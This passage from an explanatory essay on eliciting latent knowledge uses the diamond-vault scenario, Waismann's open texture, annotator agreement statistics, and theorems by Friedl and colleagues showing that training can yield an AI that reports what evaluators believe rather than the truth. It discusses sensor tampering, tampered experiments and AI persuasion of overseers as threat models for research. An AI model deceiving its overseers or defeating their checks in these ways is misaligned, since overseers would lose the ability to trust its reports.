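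MIRI objects more broadly to the assumption that one of the hypotheses is true. It argues that the actual universe will not be among them, because hypotheses have to "fit in your head". Efficient KWIK methods also exist only for simple sets of hypotheses, and a cautious learner can end up refusing very often. Li and colleagues discuss, for example, a rule that holds only when several yes-or-no conditions are all met. With *n* possible conditions, a learner that may guess makes at most *n* + 1 mistakes, while a KWIK learner may have to refuse on the order of 2^(*n*/2) times. For 40 conditions, this means at most 41 mistakes or roughly a million refusals.

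Adding each newly settled case to the data and repeating the process gains nothing here, because all the remaining hypotheses already agreed about that case.

Taylor and colleagues suggest a related use for cautious learning, which they call conservative concepts. A system that learns "screwdriver" from 10,000 examples and 10,000 counterexamples might produce absurdly tiny screwdrivers, because they are cheap and technically qualify. One remedy is to count only objects that the learner classifies as unambiguously positive. If the learner is too strict, though, only the original 10,000 examples will count. Taylor and colleagues say it is not yet clear what a reasonable conservative concept would be, or whether such concepts form a natural category.

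### Cases that vary enough to fix the concept

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) show when a set of understood cases is enough to infer what a person values from their feedback on an AI's behaviour, even if the person sometimes misreads that behaviour. They describe each episode by a list of feature strengths and assume that its value is a weighted sum of those strengths. The person gives feedback according to the features they believe are present. The task is to recover the weights well enough to determine the value of every possible episode.

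The feedback suffices if the feature list of every possible episode is a linear combination (a sum of scaled copies) of the lists that the person believed they were seeing. If nothing is known about the weights in advance, this condition is also necessary, because without it different sets of weights can fit all the feedback and still give different results for some episode.

Their theory concerns values, but the same arithmetic works for any concept that behaves like a weighted sum. As a crude model, suppose people score a dog's health from two features: how well its organs work, and whether its molecules are mirror-reversed. Case (1, 0) is an ordinary dog with fair organs, and case (2, 0) is an ordinary dog with good ones. If the weights are *a* and *b* and people give these dogs scores of 3 and 6, then

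1*a* + 0*b* = 3

2*a* + 0*b* = 6

Both equations give *a* = 3, and neither constrains *b*. A thousand more ordinary dogs would not help, because each would have a zero in the second place. If we add (1, 1), a mirrored dog with fair organs, and people who have seen what happens to it give it a score of −1, then *a* + *b* = −1, so *b* = −4, and the score of any other combination follows. For example, (2, 1) gets 6 − 4 = 2, although nobody has judged such a dog. Without the third case, the equations already fix the score of (7, 0) at 21, even though it is far outside the cases people had seen, but they leave open the score of (2, 0.1), which is close to one of them.

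For weighted sums, this condition holds exactly when the hypotheses agree. Li and colleagues use the same reasoning for an agent that is learning the cost of travelling along the edges of a network. The agent can subtract the cost of an edge described by (1, 0, 0) from the cost of one described by (1, 1, 1) to get the cost of a (0, 1, 1) edge without travelling along one. It cannot work out the cost of a (0, 0, 1) edge this way. A method that guesses the weights instead may keep taking a path that costs 13 and never discover one that costs 12.

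Lang and Forré also consider what happens when people misread the cases. In one example, an evaluator judges several pieces of code and misses a security flaw in one of them. The evaluator's feedback then does not constrain the weight on security flaws at all, and a system that learns from it could end up rewarding them. Adding another piece of code, with a flaw that the evaluator notices, determines the weight, even though the evaluator still misreads the earlier piece. People therefore don't need to understand every case, but they must sometimes recognise each kind of problem that can occur. Showing a mirrored dog to someone who has never heard of handedness would not supply the missing equation, because they would see it as another (1, 0).

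The theorem also assumes that the learner already knows the features and what the person believes about each case, or at least has a model rich enough to represent both. Lang and Forré propose using large AI models for this, and say the most speculative part of the proposal is getting such a model to reproduce a person's mistaken beliefs.

Prior knowledge can also make up for missing cases. In another of their examples, a robot hand moves around a two-by-two grid and can press a button. The evaluator sees the grid from only one side, so some different positions look the same. The feedback determines the values of all episodes if the learner knows in advance that rotating or reflecting the scene doesn't change its value, but not otherwise. That assumption is reasonable for a button, but the same assumption would lead to the dog's death.

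### Open texture

Both formal methods begin with a fixed set of hypotheses or features. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann gave a reason to doubt that any such set is complete. In his 1945 paper "Verifiability", he imagined an animal that seemed to be a cat but later grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying. People had never needed a rule for deciding whether such an animal was an extraordinary cat or something else, so their use of the word "cat" did not supply one. He raised the same doubt about a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a new kind of radiation.

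Waismann called this feature of words "open texture" and distinguished it from vagueness. "Heap" is vague because people already hesitate over small piles of sand, though they could agree on a minimum number of grains. People do not hesitate over gold, and a chemist can define it precisely, but a discovery could still raise a doubt that the definition does not resolve. He described open texture as something like the "possibility of vagueness", and thought more accurate rules could remove vagueness but not open texture.

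In the dog example, a discovery like this adds a third number to every list of features. The three cases were enough to determine two weights, but (1, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1) become (1, 0, 0), (2, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), which leave the third weight undetermined because the new feature is 0 in all of them. Nobody could have added a case to determine that weight without first thinking of the feature. A longer list of familiar situations has the same limitation, because it records what people said about cases that did not raise the new doubt.

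A concept with open texture can still be clear in some strange cases. Xu may well be right that the presence of a diamond stays clear in very alien worlds, since most of what could change about a world has nothing to do with whether a stone is a diamond. But people would have to examine "healthy" and "alive" separately. People can also settle particular unclear cases as they find them. They could rule that a mirrored dog is not healthy, for instance, but they would still have to decide what to say about a dog that never grows old.

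## Testing whether humans could verify the answer in principle

One could ask whether people would be able to check the answer, rather than whether the situation is familiar. A jeweller with the right instrument, for example, may detect a kind of fake they have never seen before. Which situations pass this test depends almost entirely on what "able" means.

### Four strengths of "could verify"

On the strictest reading, people can verify an answer only if their existing sensors are enough to establish it. An open theft passes this test because the camera shows an empty pedestal, but a glass fake that looks like the diamond on camera fails.

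A looser reading allows any sensor that people could build and read. The glass fake now meets the criterion, because a jeweller's thermal probe would distinguish glass from diamond, which conducts heat far better. A fake that Mark Xu described in the Alignment Research Center thread might not meet the criterion, because only an unfamiliar kind of imaging would expose it, and people might obtain the image without understanding what it showed.

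AI assistance might help with that. Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" for all the ordinary ways in which people improve their picture of the world, from reading books to running experiments, and they consider using AI to speed these up. An assistant could teach people the physics behind the image, or split the job of interpreting it into steps small enough for a person to check. Even assuming for the sake of argument that such assistants are honest, they find that the approach may require too much computation. They want a method that needs only slightly more computation than training the original AI, and learning to explain something may take much more than learning to predict it. For example, a model that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does could well take far more computation to train than a future version of AlphaFold, the protein-structure model. The phrase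 "with AI assistance" is therefore too vague unless it specifies how much computation is allowed.

On the loosest reading, the criterion is only what a hypothetical person would answer if they knew what had happened, however they found out. In Xu's second example in the thread, a human is replaced by a copy that no test people understand would expose. Someone who knew that the original had been taken away could say so. The question needs careful wording, because people may disagree about whether a perfect copy is the same person, but whether the original has left the room is much clearer.

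| Situation and question | Present sensors | Any sensor people could build and read | AI assistance | Someone who knew what had happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open theft: is the diamond there? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Glass fake: is the stone a diamond? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fake that only unfamiliar imaging exposes: is the stone a diamond? | No | No | Yes, if people can learn to read the image | Yes |
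| Copied human: has the original left the room? | No | No | No, if nobody can explain a test in time | Yes |
| Atoms replaced one by one: is it the same diamond? | No | No | No | No |

Whether people could verify an answer "with present sensors" depends partly on how much time we imagine them spending. Christiano and colleagues imagine a camera with a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. Someone operating the vault by hand thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer who sees the same footage and actions thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong, and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. The observer could have found the attack with the existing sensors by working through all hundred flaws. But if the operator had encrypted a message, an equally clever observer might need exponentially long to recover it.

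### Sensors that work as intended

In the Alignment Research Center thread, Xu describes the last reading more simply as the answer people would give if the sensors were "working as intended". This handles a hacked camera well. We imagine the camera repaired, leave everything else in the vault as it is, and ask what a viewer would say. The second step is easy to overlook, but it is needed because the thief might have stayed home if the camera had been working all evening, and the owner asked where the diamond actually is.

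The gloss is less helpful when nothing is wrong with the camera, because the glass fake still looks like a diamond and the viewer still answers yes. Nor does it help to say that the sensors were intended to detect diamonds, so a camera that can't tell diamond from glass isn't working as intended. "Working as intended" would then mean "leading people to the right answer", and the gloss would no longer help us find out whether there is a right answer. The atom-by-atom replacement is a different problem, because viewers with a perfect camera would say without hesitation that it is the same diamond, and might start to disagree only when someone told them its history. That history doesn't matter for Xu's own example, which was whether a diamond is present.

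### The argument over experiments

Kumar holds that a real difference must show up in some possible experience. Accordingly, he proposed in the Alignment Research Center thread using a model that suggests experiments to reveal such differences. For the glass fake, it might suggest touching the stone with a thermal probe. The owner expects the reading for diamond and gets the reading for glass. This approach is appealing because the owner never has to trust a reporter's claims.

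Xu's two examples were replies to this proposal. A model could suggest the unfamiliar scan, but the AI might be the only one able to interpret the image for the owner. That brings back the original problem of getting the AI to report what it knows. In the case of the copied human, there may be no test whose result people would understand. The examples show that Kumar's principle doesn't supply a method, because the experience that differs may mean nothing to the person having it. They don't refute the principle, since a scan of the fake does differ from a scan of a diamond.

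Christiano added that the experiment itself may involve tampering. For example, the model might suggest putting the stone through a scanner that swaps it for another stone or displays a false result. Because an experiment is a sequence of actions, searching for experiments that look decisive has the same weakness as searching for vault plans that look safe. The owner would have to know that the procedure was harmless before relying on its result.

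In an exchange about what it means to understand a state of the world, Christiano pointed out that people's forecasts are almost always much worse than the predictor's, even for typical actions. A model that simply looked for experiments with results people don't expect would therefore find many. It could ask the owner to predict the exact pattern of dust on the vault floor, and the owner would be wrong whether or not the diamond was safe. To be useful, the model has to pick surprises that bear on the diamond, and to do that it must already connect its own picture of the vault with the owner's concept.

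*Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, a post on the research center's website, discusses a version that relies on forecasts of experiments. The developer installs randomly chosen sensors in randomly chosen ways and trains a model to predict a sensor's reading from its description. A person can then consult the predicted readings of many sensors that nobody has installed. This would be an easy way to approach the second strength of verification, and a hypothetical thermal probe cannot swap the stone. But the model predicts what the sensors would show, which may differ from what is in the vault. If a plan fills the vault with machines that would corrupt any new sensor, an accurate model will predict a reassuring reading from each one.

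Kumar saw that much of the disagreement depended on what people "can" observe, and thought it would be instructive to rewrite the discussion without words like "possible". Specifying the permitted sensors, assistants and budget partly does this.

### Definite answers that nobody can check

Christiano's toy universe is an argument that a case can be clear without being verifiable. The four-cell object in the Game of Life is definitely a square or definitely a ring, even if the observers on the grid can never learn which.

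Facts like this also exist outside artificial universes. Suppose the thief tossed a coin in the dark vault, let it land, and pocketed it without looking. It landed heads or tails, but by the next morning there may be no trace that would let anyone work out which. We usually think the question still has an answer after the traces fade.

The toy universe also shows that a question can have a definite answer that the AI doesn't know. In Christiano and colleagues' version, the predictor assigns a probability to every possible history of the grid, discards histories that conflict with the observed totals, and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. A direct translator then adds up the probabilities of the remaining histories in which the pattern is present. Suppose that histories with a square start out nine times as probable as histories with a ring, and that all of them fit the totals. When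 asked whether the object is a square, the direct translator will report 0.9 however long anyone watches. The predictor could do better only if an earlier event, such as the collision that produced the object, had left evidence in the totals. So in some clear cases neither elicitation nor human checking can settle the answer, and a reporter that leaves it uncertain is not hiding anything.

Verifiability is not sufficient to make a case clear. A definite result is good evidence of a clear case only when the test measures what the concept depends on, and people have to establish that separately. For example, many diamonds have a tiny serial number laser-cut into the edge, which an owner can check under magnification. If a machine replaces every atom with another in the same position, the number is still there, and the check gives the result "same diamond" every time. People adopted the serial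 number because it ordinarily goes with being the same stone. After the replacement, the number may be the same even though the stone is not, and repeating the check will not show whether this has happened. The thermal probe does better because it tests whether the stone is diamond, which is an easier question. The answer depends on what the stone is made of now, and heat conduction is closely tied to that.

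If a procedure counts as "verifying" an answer only when there was a right answer to find, then verifiability is enough to make a case clear, but only by definition. Nobody could use it to discover which cases are clear.

The first three strengths are therefore not necessary, and without this stipulation they are not sufficient either. The fourth is necessary and sufficient, or very nearly, because it almost repeats the definition of a narrow question, so it may be circular. It is also the only one that nobody can carry out in a hard case. When people can check an answer, they get a label they can use for training, but the fourth strength establishes at most that a correct label exists.

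### Observable and latent variables

Friedl and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to describe precisely what an evaluator can and cannot check. In these diagrams, arrows between variables run from causes to effects. Some variables describe the environment, others are decisions, and a utility variable represents the score used in training. The variables with arrows into a decision are observable to whoever makes it, and all the others are latent at that point.

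Their main example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Sunshine affects these measurements, so the AI can make a reasonable guess about it, but sunshine does not directly affect the AI's answer. If the developers see only these reports, sunshine is latent for them too. They can still reward answers that agree with their own best guess, but the score cannot depend directly on whether the sun was shining.

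A variable can stop being latent, as Neptune's position did when Johann Galle observed the planet through his telescope. In the diagram, the telescope adds an arrow from the planet to his decision. His observation corrected the calculated position by one degree, improving on an inference that was already good.

The first two strengths of verification are easy to express in this notation. A person can verify an answer with present sensors if the variables they now observe always determine it, and with better sensors if the observed variables would always determine it once arrows from more variables were added. AI assistance is harder to represent, because it may improve the person's understanding without changing the arrows. Friedl and colleagues assume that every agent makes the best use of its own model of the world, and their main theorems also give the evaluator a correct model, so the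 evaluator makes mistakes only because it lacks information. Someone who knew everything that had happened would have an arrow from every variable.

The framework also distinguishes truthful answers, which give the variable's actual value, from honest ones, which give the value the agent considers most probable. Friedl and colleagues describe a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If the linesmen wrongly report an offside and the referee repeats the call, the referee is honest but not truthful. Checking an answer against the facts tests only whether it is truthful. This matters less for very capable agents. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable agent will be right whenever it is honest, provided its observations determine the answer. Rewarding truthful answers would then seem a good way to train honesty.

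### What the impossibility theorem establishes

Problems arise when conditions change. In the weather example, the AI might move to a hotter country, or the wind gauge might jam and always show "no wind". Friedl and colleagues call an agent robustly capable on a set of conditions if it behaves optimally, according to the score, in each of them. They consider an evaluator who gives a point to any answer that matches the evaluator's own best guess.

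The theorem has two main premises. The first is that the evaluator makes no mistakes in any of the training conditions but makes some in at least one other condition. The second is that the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce any agent that behaves optimally in training. If both hold, training may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator, which is a human simulator when the evaluator is human.

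The proof compares the goal of giving the true answer with the goal of giving the evaluator's answer. The two answers are the same in the training conditions, so the same behaviour is optimal for both goals there. An agent that is optimal for the second goal both in and outside training does perfectly in training, so an indifferent strategy may produce it. This agent gives the evaluator's answer even when the evaluator is mistaken.

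In a hypothetical example, tampering is always obvious in 100 training episodes at the vault, and an honest agent and a simulator both answer all 100 correctly. In 100 later episodes, 20 contain a fake that the evaluator misses but the AI can detect. The honest agent gets 100 right and the simulator gets 80. If the evaluator scored these later episodes, the simulator would get 100 points and the honest agent 80.

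A companion theorem covers an evaluator who makes mistakes in training. If the AI can learn to predict those mistakes, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. For example, if 10 of 1,000 training episodes contain such a fake and the evaluator marks all ten as diamonds, an honest agent can score only 990, while the simulator scores 1,000. Random mistakes are less harmful. If the evaluator presses the wrong button once in a hundred episodes for no discernible reason, the truth is still the best guess about which button the evaluator will press, and honesty may remain the best policy.

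The main theorem depends heavily on the indifference premise. The abstract describes the result as covering any feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour, but the formal version also requires that developers have no grounds for expecting one robustly capable agent over another. If they knew, for example, that their training procedure favoured fast reporters and that the direct translator was faster, the theorem would not apply. It also does not cover feedback based on the model's internal workings, which Friedl and colleagues suggest as a direction for further research. The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty based only on good behaviour in training.

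Better verification removes the difficulty only if it leaves no conditions in which the evaluator errs. Suppose the developers use extra sensors to label training episodes. *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* explains that a reporter can match those labels by predicting the readings of all the sensors and what a person would infer from them. This need not take much more computation than simulating a person with one camera. Hiding the extra sensors may not help, because the AI might notice them or guess their positions from the developers' past actions. If it is unsure whether a sensor exists, it can still predict the reading and simulate a person who sees it.

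The same thing happens when the labels come from someone who knows what happened. If the operator who exploited flaw 9 labels the episode, a reporter that simulates a hasty observer gets it wrong, but one that simulates an observer who patiently checks all hundred flaws gets it right. Christiano and colleagues point out that this second reporter could still miss an attack that corrupts the camera's memory through an unknown property of transistors. Each improvement in checking rules out some human simulators but leaves others that simulate a better-equipped human.

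These results all concern hidden facts rather than unsettled questions, because Friedl and colleagues assume that developers and AI share one set of variables, each with a value. Someone who could observe every variable could answer every question, so the framework passes the loosest test of verifiability by construction. This makes the theorem more striking, because it shows that honesty is not guaranteed even with all the conceptual difficulties removed.

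## Testing whether unaided observers would agree

One way to find out whether a question has a clear answer is to ask several people and see whether they agree. Under this test, an outcome is a clear case if people would all describe it the same way without advice from an AI and without learning new concepts for the purpose.

Counting how many people agree is one way to measure whether an answer is unambiguous, but it goes beyond what Christiano and colleagues committed to. They do not define a clear case by agreement or specify who has to find the answer unambiguous. In the abstract of a talk, Christiano described the straightforward cases as those with "little doubt" about what the model knows or how to describe it to a human, without saying whose doubt counts.

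A commenter in the Alignment Research Center thread suggested a related approach, in which an AI could take some kind of average when people converge on a few sensible answers and should give their opinion little weight when they don't. Charlie Steiner doubted that agreement among some people shows an idea is good, since people sometimes make catastrophic judgements.

### Agreement about footage and about events

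The test has to use people's verdicts on a full and true description of what happened. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and leaves a piece of cut glass on the pedestal. A hundred people who watch the video all say that the diamond is still there. Their agreement shows only what the video looks like, and training a reporter on their answers would favour the human simulator. If the same people learn about the theft and the glass, they will say that the diamond is gone.

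But somebody has to write the description, and the wording can affect the verdict. One writer might say the machine renewed the diamond over several years, exchanging each atom for an identical one. Another might say the machine carried the diamond out of the vault atom by atom and left an exact copy behind. Both accounts are accurate. Suppose that 95 of 100 people who read the first say the owner's diamond is still there, but only 10 of 100 who read the second do. A tester who used only one account would find at least 90% agreement and record a clear case, but the two accounts would give opposite verdicts.

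It would be better to have several people write accounts independently, give each account to a different group of readers, and call the case clear only if every group reaches the same verdict. This would turn Christiano's rough test for a definitely wrong answer into an experiment. The glass fake should pass, because it is hard to write a complete account of that theft that would lead readers to say the diamond is on the pedestal. But a writer could get them to say so by leaving out the thief, so someone still has to judge which accounts are complete.

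The account also mustn't contain the answer. If it includes the sentence "the diamond is gone", readers will agree only because the writer has told them the answer. An account that mentions a piece of cut glass at least tests whether people would call it a diamond.

### What "unaided" prevents and what it costs

Christiano and colleagues suggest training an AI critic to point out how a labeller's confident answer might be wrong. Such a critic could catch mistakes that a hundred unaided viewers would all make. But Christiano and colleagues concede in a footnote that a sufficiently sophisticated AI may be able to make a person uncertain under any conditions. They hope methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, would protect against this.

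Persuasion of that kind would ruin an agreement test. An AI could make a plain theft look debatable, or talk everyone into the same view of a borderline case. New concepts cause a subtler problem. If an AI taught people a notion of sameness on which a stone is still the same stone after all its atoms are replaced, they might well agree that the diamond was still there, but they would no longer be answering the owner's question. If the test excludes AI advice and new concepts, any agreement comes from the concepts people already had.

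The drawback is that some facts need explaining. Mark Xu's example of a fake that only an unfamiliar kind of imaging would expose is difficult because unaided observers cannot read the image, and a tester who summarises it as "the stone is not a diamond" gives the answer away. Sometimes the tester can state facts about the stone and let people draw the conclusion. For example, moissanite, a diamond substitute that can fool a thermal probe, is made of silicon and carbon, while diamond is made only of carbon. But anyone who had never heard of carbon would first need a chemistry lesson, and it is not obvious at what point such a lesson would change what they mean by "diamond" rather than just inform them about the stone.

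The test also needs someone who knows the true story. In the builder's game, the breaker makes the story up. In training, the person who staged a theft can write the account. But during operation, the AI may be the only one who knows what a plan would do. If the AI writes the account, the test depends on the AI being honest, which is what elicitation was supposed to ensure. The vault's owner can still run the test in advance on the kinds of event people have thought of, to learn whether the word "diamond" applies in each.

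### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which two people agree, but this can be high by chance if both of them nearly always give the same answer. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance. Suppose two observers each judge 100 outcomes, and each says yes to 90 of them:

| | Second observer: yes | Second observer: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First observer: yes | 85 | 5 | 90 |
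| First observer: no | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 85 + 5 = 90 outcomes, so the observed agreement is 0.90. If each had given the same number of yeses but scattered them at random, both would say yes with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both would say no with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Chance agreement is therefore 0.82, and

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

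A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80 if each observer had said yes to half the outcomes. The lower figure reflects a real weakness in agreement on "no" answers, which matter most for a vault. Of the 15 outcomes that at least one observer said no to, the observers agreed on only 5.

Kappa has limited use in the clear-case test. If both observers say yes to all 100 outcomes, chance agreement is 1 and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Kappa also describes a whole set of cases, whereas the test concerns one question about one situation. The test therefore calls for many observers per case. If one person in ten would dissent, two randomly chosen observers will both give the majority answer 81% of the time. Twenty observers will all give it about 12% of the time, and fifty about 0.5% of the time.

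Agreement can be low even for everyday camera images. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), people given written rules sorted frames into five classes, mostly by how much cloud hid the view. Of 676 frames with at least two labellers, 58% got a unanimous label, and the median kappa between pairs of labellers was 0.31. The person whose labels served as the reference relabelled 232 frames three months later and changed 54% of the labels. Differences between people's concepts can't explain these changes, because the same person chose both labels. Most of the changes were small. Among the 161 frames given a visibility class both times, 94% of the new labels differed by at most one class, and 89% stayed on the same side of a simpler division into good and poor. So a picture can be close to a clear case for a coarse question but not for a finer one.

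The result also depends on which answers observers can give. GoEmotions, a large collection of emotion labels, let annotators mark a text as very unclear, and 3,411 of its 211,225 rows carry that mark. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) treats this mark as a judgement, different from denying that the text expresses an emotion and from not answering. One annotator in the study named a core emotion for only 184 of 1,677 items, and much of that person's apparent disagreement with others came from the items where they named none. For the vault, observers should be able to answer "that depends what you mean", and the tester should count only agreement on a definite verdict, because otherwise a question that everyone considers unsettled would pass as a clear case.

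### Causes of disagreement

Observers may disagree because the question is unsettled, but they may also disagree for other reasons. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) uses "error" for labels from an annotator who did not follow the instructions, "ambiguity" for instructions that do not determine the label, and "impossibility" for items that lack the necessary information. Annotators may also answer according to their own values or beliefs. The glass fake on video is a case of impossibility, because the relevant fact is hidden. The diamond with replaced atoms is closer to ambiguity, for which the recommended remedy is better instructions. A rule about what counts as the same diamond would produce agreement, but on a more precise question than the owner asked.

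Careless labelling tends to produce a different pattern of disagreement from ambiguous texts. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), annotators labelled the sentiment of political texts in Setswana, a southern African language. The most common disagreement in every batch was between "negative" and "neutral", with 1,448 pairwise cases overall. The study attributes this to indirect criticism, which in Setswana political language can fall between stating a fact and expressing a feeling. In batches 5 to 7, agreement (measured by kappa) fell because confusion increased between all the labels at once, which fits inattentive labelling better than harder texts. This method needs many labels collected over a long period, so it can show which labels are hard to tell apart but not why annotators disagreed about a single case.

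One way to tell whether people disagree because a question is ambiguous or because they lack facts is to give them more facts. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski did something similar in 2019 with judgements about whether one sentence follows from another. According to *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026), people still disagreed when given more context, which suggests that the task itself was ambiguous.

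Without that step, researchers can easily put a hidden fact in the wrong category. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) examined 100 items in which three workers had named the unstated connection between two pieces of text. Of the workers' labels, 35% matched at least one colleague's, 31% differed because of what the study calls inherent ambiguity, 8% differed because of the task's design, and others differed because of its cognitive demands. One example of inherent ambiguity is a fragment of a novel in which the characters' relationship is unclear without the rest of the book. Reading the book might make the relationship clear, so some of the 31% were probably answers to questions that have definite answers.

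Another approach is to ask people for their reasons. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) describes VariErr, a data set built to separate mistakes from legitimate disagreement. Four annotators judged whether the first sentence in each of about 500 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. They could choose more than one label and explained each choice in a sentence, producing 1,933 explained labels. In a second round, each annotator judged whether every explanation, including their own, plausibly supported its label. A label with an implausible explanation is probably a mistake, while plausible explanations for two different labels suggest that both are defensible. The vault's owner could use the same procedure with full accounts of events. An observer who says "it's the same diamond, because it never left the pedestal" might withdraw the answer after rereading the account,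 or colleagues who disagree might find the reason plausible.

Mistakes may account for only a small part of disagreement in some tasks. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports an analysis of two data sets in which people compared answers from AI models. People disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and less than a quarter of those cases were due purely to annotation error. However, choosing the better of two answers is partly a matter of taste, and questions in narrow elicitation should leave much less room for taste.

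### Shared errors and disputed facts

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a model that shows why adding observers cannot correct every mistake. In its basic form, the label that annotator *i* gives item *j* on occasion *t* is

*Y*ᵢⱼₜ = *μ*ⱼ + *β*ⱼ + *ρ*ᵢ + *σ*ᵢⱼₜ.

Here *μ* is the true label, *β* is error caused by the item, *ρ* is a lasting tendency of the annotator, and *σ* is a momentary lapse, such as from tiredness. Asking the same people again averages out the lapses, and asking more people averages out their individual tendencies unless these all point the same way. This leaves *μ* + *β*. If 1 stands for "diamond" and 0 for "not a diamond", the glass fake on video has a *μ* of 0 and a *β* of 1, so the average stays at 1 however many people watch. A shared mistaken theory, such as the belief in miasma, would have a similar effect.

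Chew and colleagues fitted an extended version of the model to VariErr and found evidence for all its components. However, *β* covers both ambiguous items and merely difficult ones, so the vault's owner could not tell from a large value whether the question had an answer. They also provide a check for whether a task behaves as though it had one truth for everyone or a different one for each annotator. But the check applies to a whole task, and a single task can contain both the glass fake and the replaced atoms.

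Paying observers to agree can make shared errors worse. *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (Waggoner and Chen, 2014) analyses schemes that reward two people according to how close their reports are, for use when nobody can check the answers. Such schemes do not bring out everything the participants privately know. A jeweller who notices something odd about the stone, but expects the other observer to miss it, will earn more by reporting a diamond.

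Observers can also disagree about a question that has a definite answer. In an example from Chew and colleagues, two annotators each judge twice whether vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures. It can, but only the annotator with medical expertise says so, and both give the same answer each time. A full account of the facts would remove many disagreements like this one, but not all. Two Go players may disagree about whether a group is alive even though the position determines the answer, so their disagreement is not evidence that "alive" lacks a clear meaning there. Discarding every disputed case would therefore exclude some of the questions for which people would most want a stronger player's knowledge.

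## Testing whether the normal causal explanation holds

In the appendix that explains narrow elicitation, Christiano and colleagues rely mainly on questions about why things look as they do. They ask whether the thing on camera looks like a diamond or a person for the usual reason, without trying to settle whether it counts as one. People who disagree about whether a stone is still the same diamond may agree completely about why it looks the same.

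In the Alignment Research Center thread, Christiano tried to describe what people mean when they say that the diamond is sitting there and nothing weird has happened to it. They are referring to something in the world, and that same thing leads them to expect a still picture from the camera. He thought it could be unambiguous that this thing had happened, even if people understood little else about the state of the vault.

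### The normal story and its rivals

The appendix's example is about people rather than a diamond. In it, a forecast shows people who look safe and seem to have the kind of lives they want. A viewer will assume that the AI met their needs, that they went on living normally, and that working sensors recorded them. Christiano and colleagues list other histories that would produce the same footage, starting with the recording and working back to the people in it.

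| What the viewer assumes | What may have happened instead |
|---|---|
| The data come from the camera | The data come from somewhere else |
| The camera's light detectors work | The detectors have failed |
| The camera is pointing at people | The camera is pointing at a moving picture of a person |
| The figures in the room are human | The figures are automata that look human |
| The people are as happy as they look | The people are actors who have learned to look happy |
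| People's own brains produce their behaviour | The original people are there, but tiny computers control some of their neurons |

They leave the list open. In each of these histories, the scene looks ordinary only because someone did extra work, which the normal history doesn't require. A screen in front of the camera could show almost anything, so it shows people going about their day only if someone carefully prepared the pictures. Computers that control a person's neurons could produce a very wide range of behaviour, so the behaviour resembles the person's own only if someone operates the computers with that aim.

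When the normal causal explanation fails, a reporter doesn't have to describe what actually happened. Suppose someone has kidnapped a person and left a double. We can ask the reporter why the figure on camera looks like the person who was there yesterday. The normal answer is that people don't change much in a day. The reporter must not give that answer here, but it may attribute the resemblance to chance.

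### ARC's border cases

Christiano and colleagues discuss several cases in which the right answer is doubtful. Two of them involve tiny machines in Bob's brain. In one, Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and he says "7" because the machines altered the electric field in one of his neurons. A reporter may attribute the answer to randomness, since people have no other explanation for it and know no more about the detailed chemistry of neurons than about the machines.

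If Alice asks for the capital of France and Bob says "Paris", people do have an explanation, which is that he knows the answer and is inclined to give it honestly. This explanation refers to a real process in his brain, even if they have no idea how it works. Suppose someone has replaced that part of his brain with machines that compute the answer and make him say it. It would then be plainly wrong to say he answered "Paris" because he learned it in school. So the verdict depends on whether people had an explanation that the machines have made false. This test can miss cases where someone steers Bob's "random" choices for a purpose, and Christiano and colleagues leave such subtle manipulation to other methods.

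In the chair case, an AI describes the world as constantly changing fields, while its overseers think of solid objects that stay put. If someone asks whether this is the chair they were sitting on a minute ago, the AI should still say yes. For the person asking, its being the same chair explains why it looks practically identical at 7:05 and 7:06. If somebody secretly swapped it for a lookalike at 7:05, it would look the same because they chose a good match, not because nothing had happened to it. The normal explanation would also fail if they replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time during that minute, although it is then less clear whether to call the result the same chair.

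In the ship of Theseus puzzle, people replace a ship's planks one by one until none of the originals remain. Christiano and colleagues don't much care whether it is still the same ship. It looks the same after many years because the people repairing it tend to choose similar parts, and a reporter should be able to distinguish this explanation from others. Replacement is the normal explanation for why an old ship keeps its shape, but not for why a chair looks the same after a minute.

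In the Alignment Research Center thread, Mark Xu applied the same idea to the slowly replaced diamond. He expected an AI to answer "no" if asked whether the stone looks as it does for the normal causal reasons, because diamonds don't normally keep their appearance by having their pieces swapped for identical ones. He did not expect the AI to work out whether people would, after more thought, call it the same diamond.

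The tentative verdicts on miasma are based on the same reasoning. The flu at the party has the kind of cause that normally produces such clusters of illness, whereas a poisoner who targets the people on the guest list produces the same pattern through an unrelated cause.

In the last case, someone asks an AI to make a strawberry on a plate from scratch. Christiano and colleagues don't require a correct answer to "is that really a strawberry?", because it is unclear which patterns of atoms count. But people can ask why the object is the way it is. If the AI assembled it by methods alien to them, the best available explanation may be that the atoms came together at random, or that something beyond their understanding happened. A strawberry picked from a plant has a very different explanation, which people can follow.

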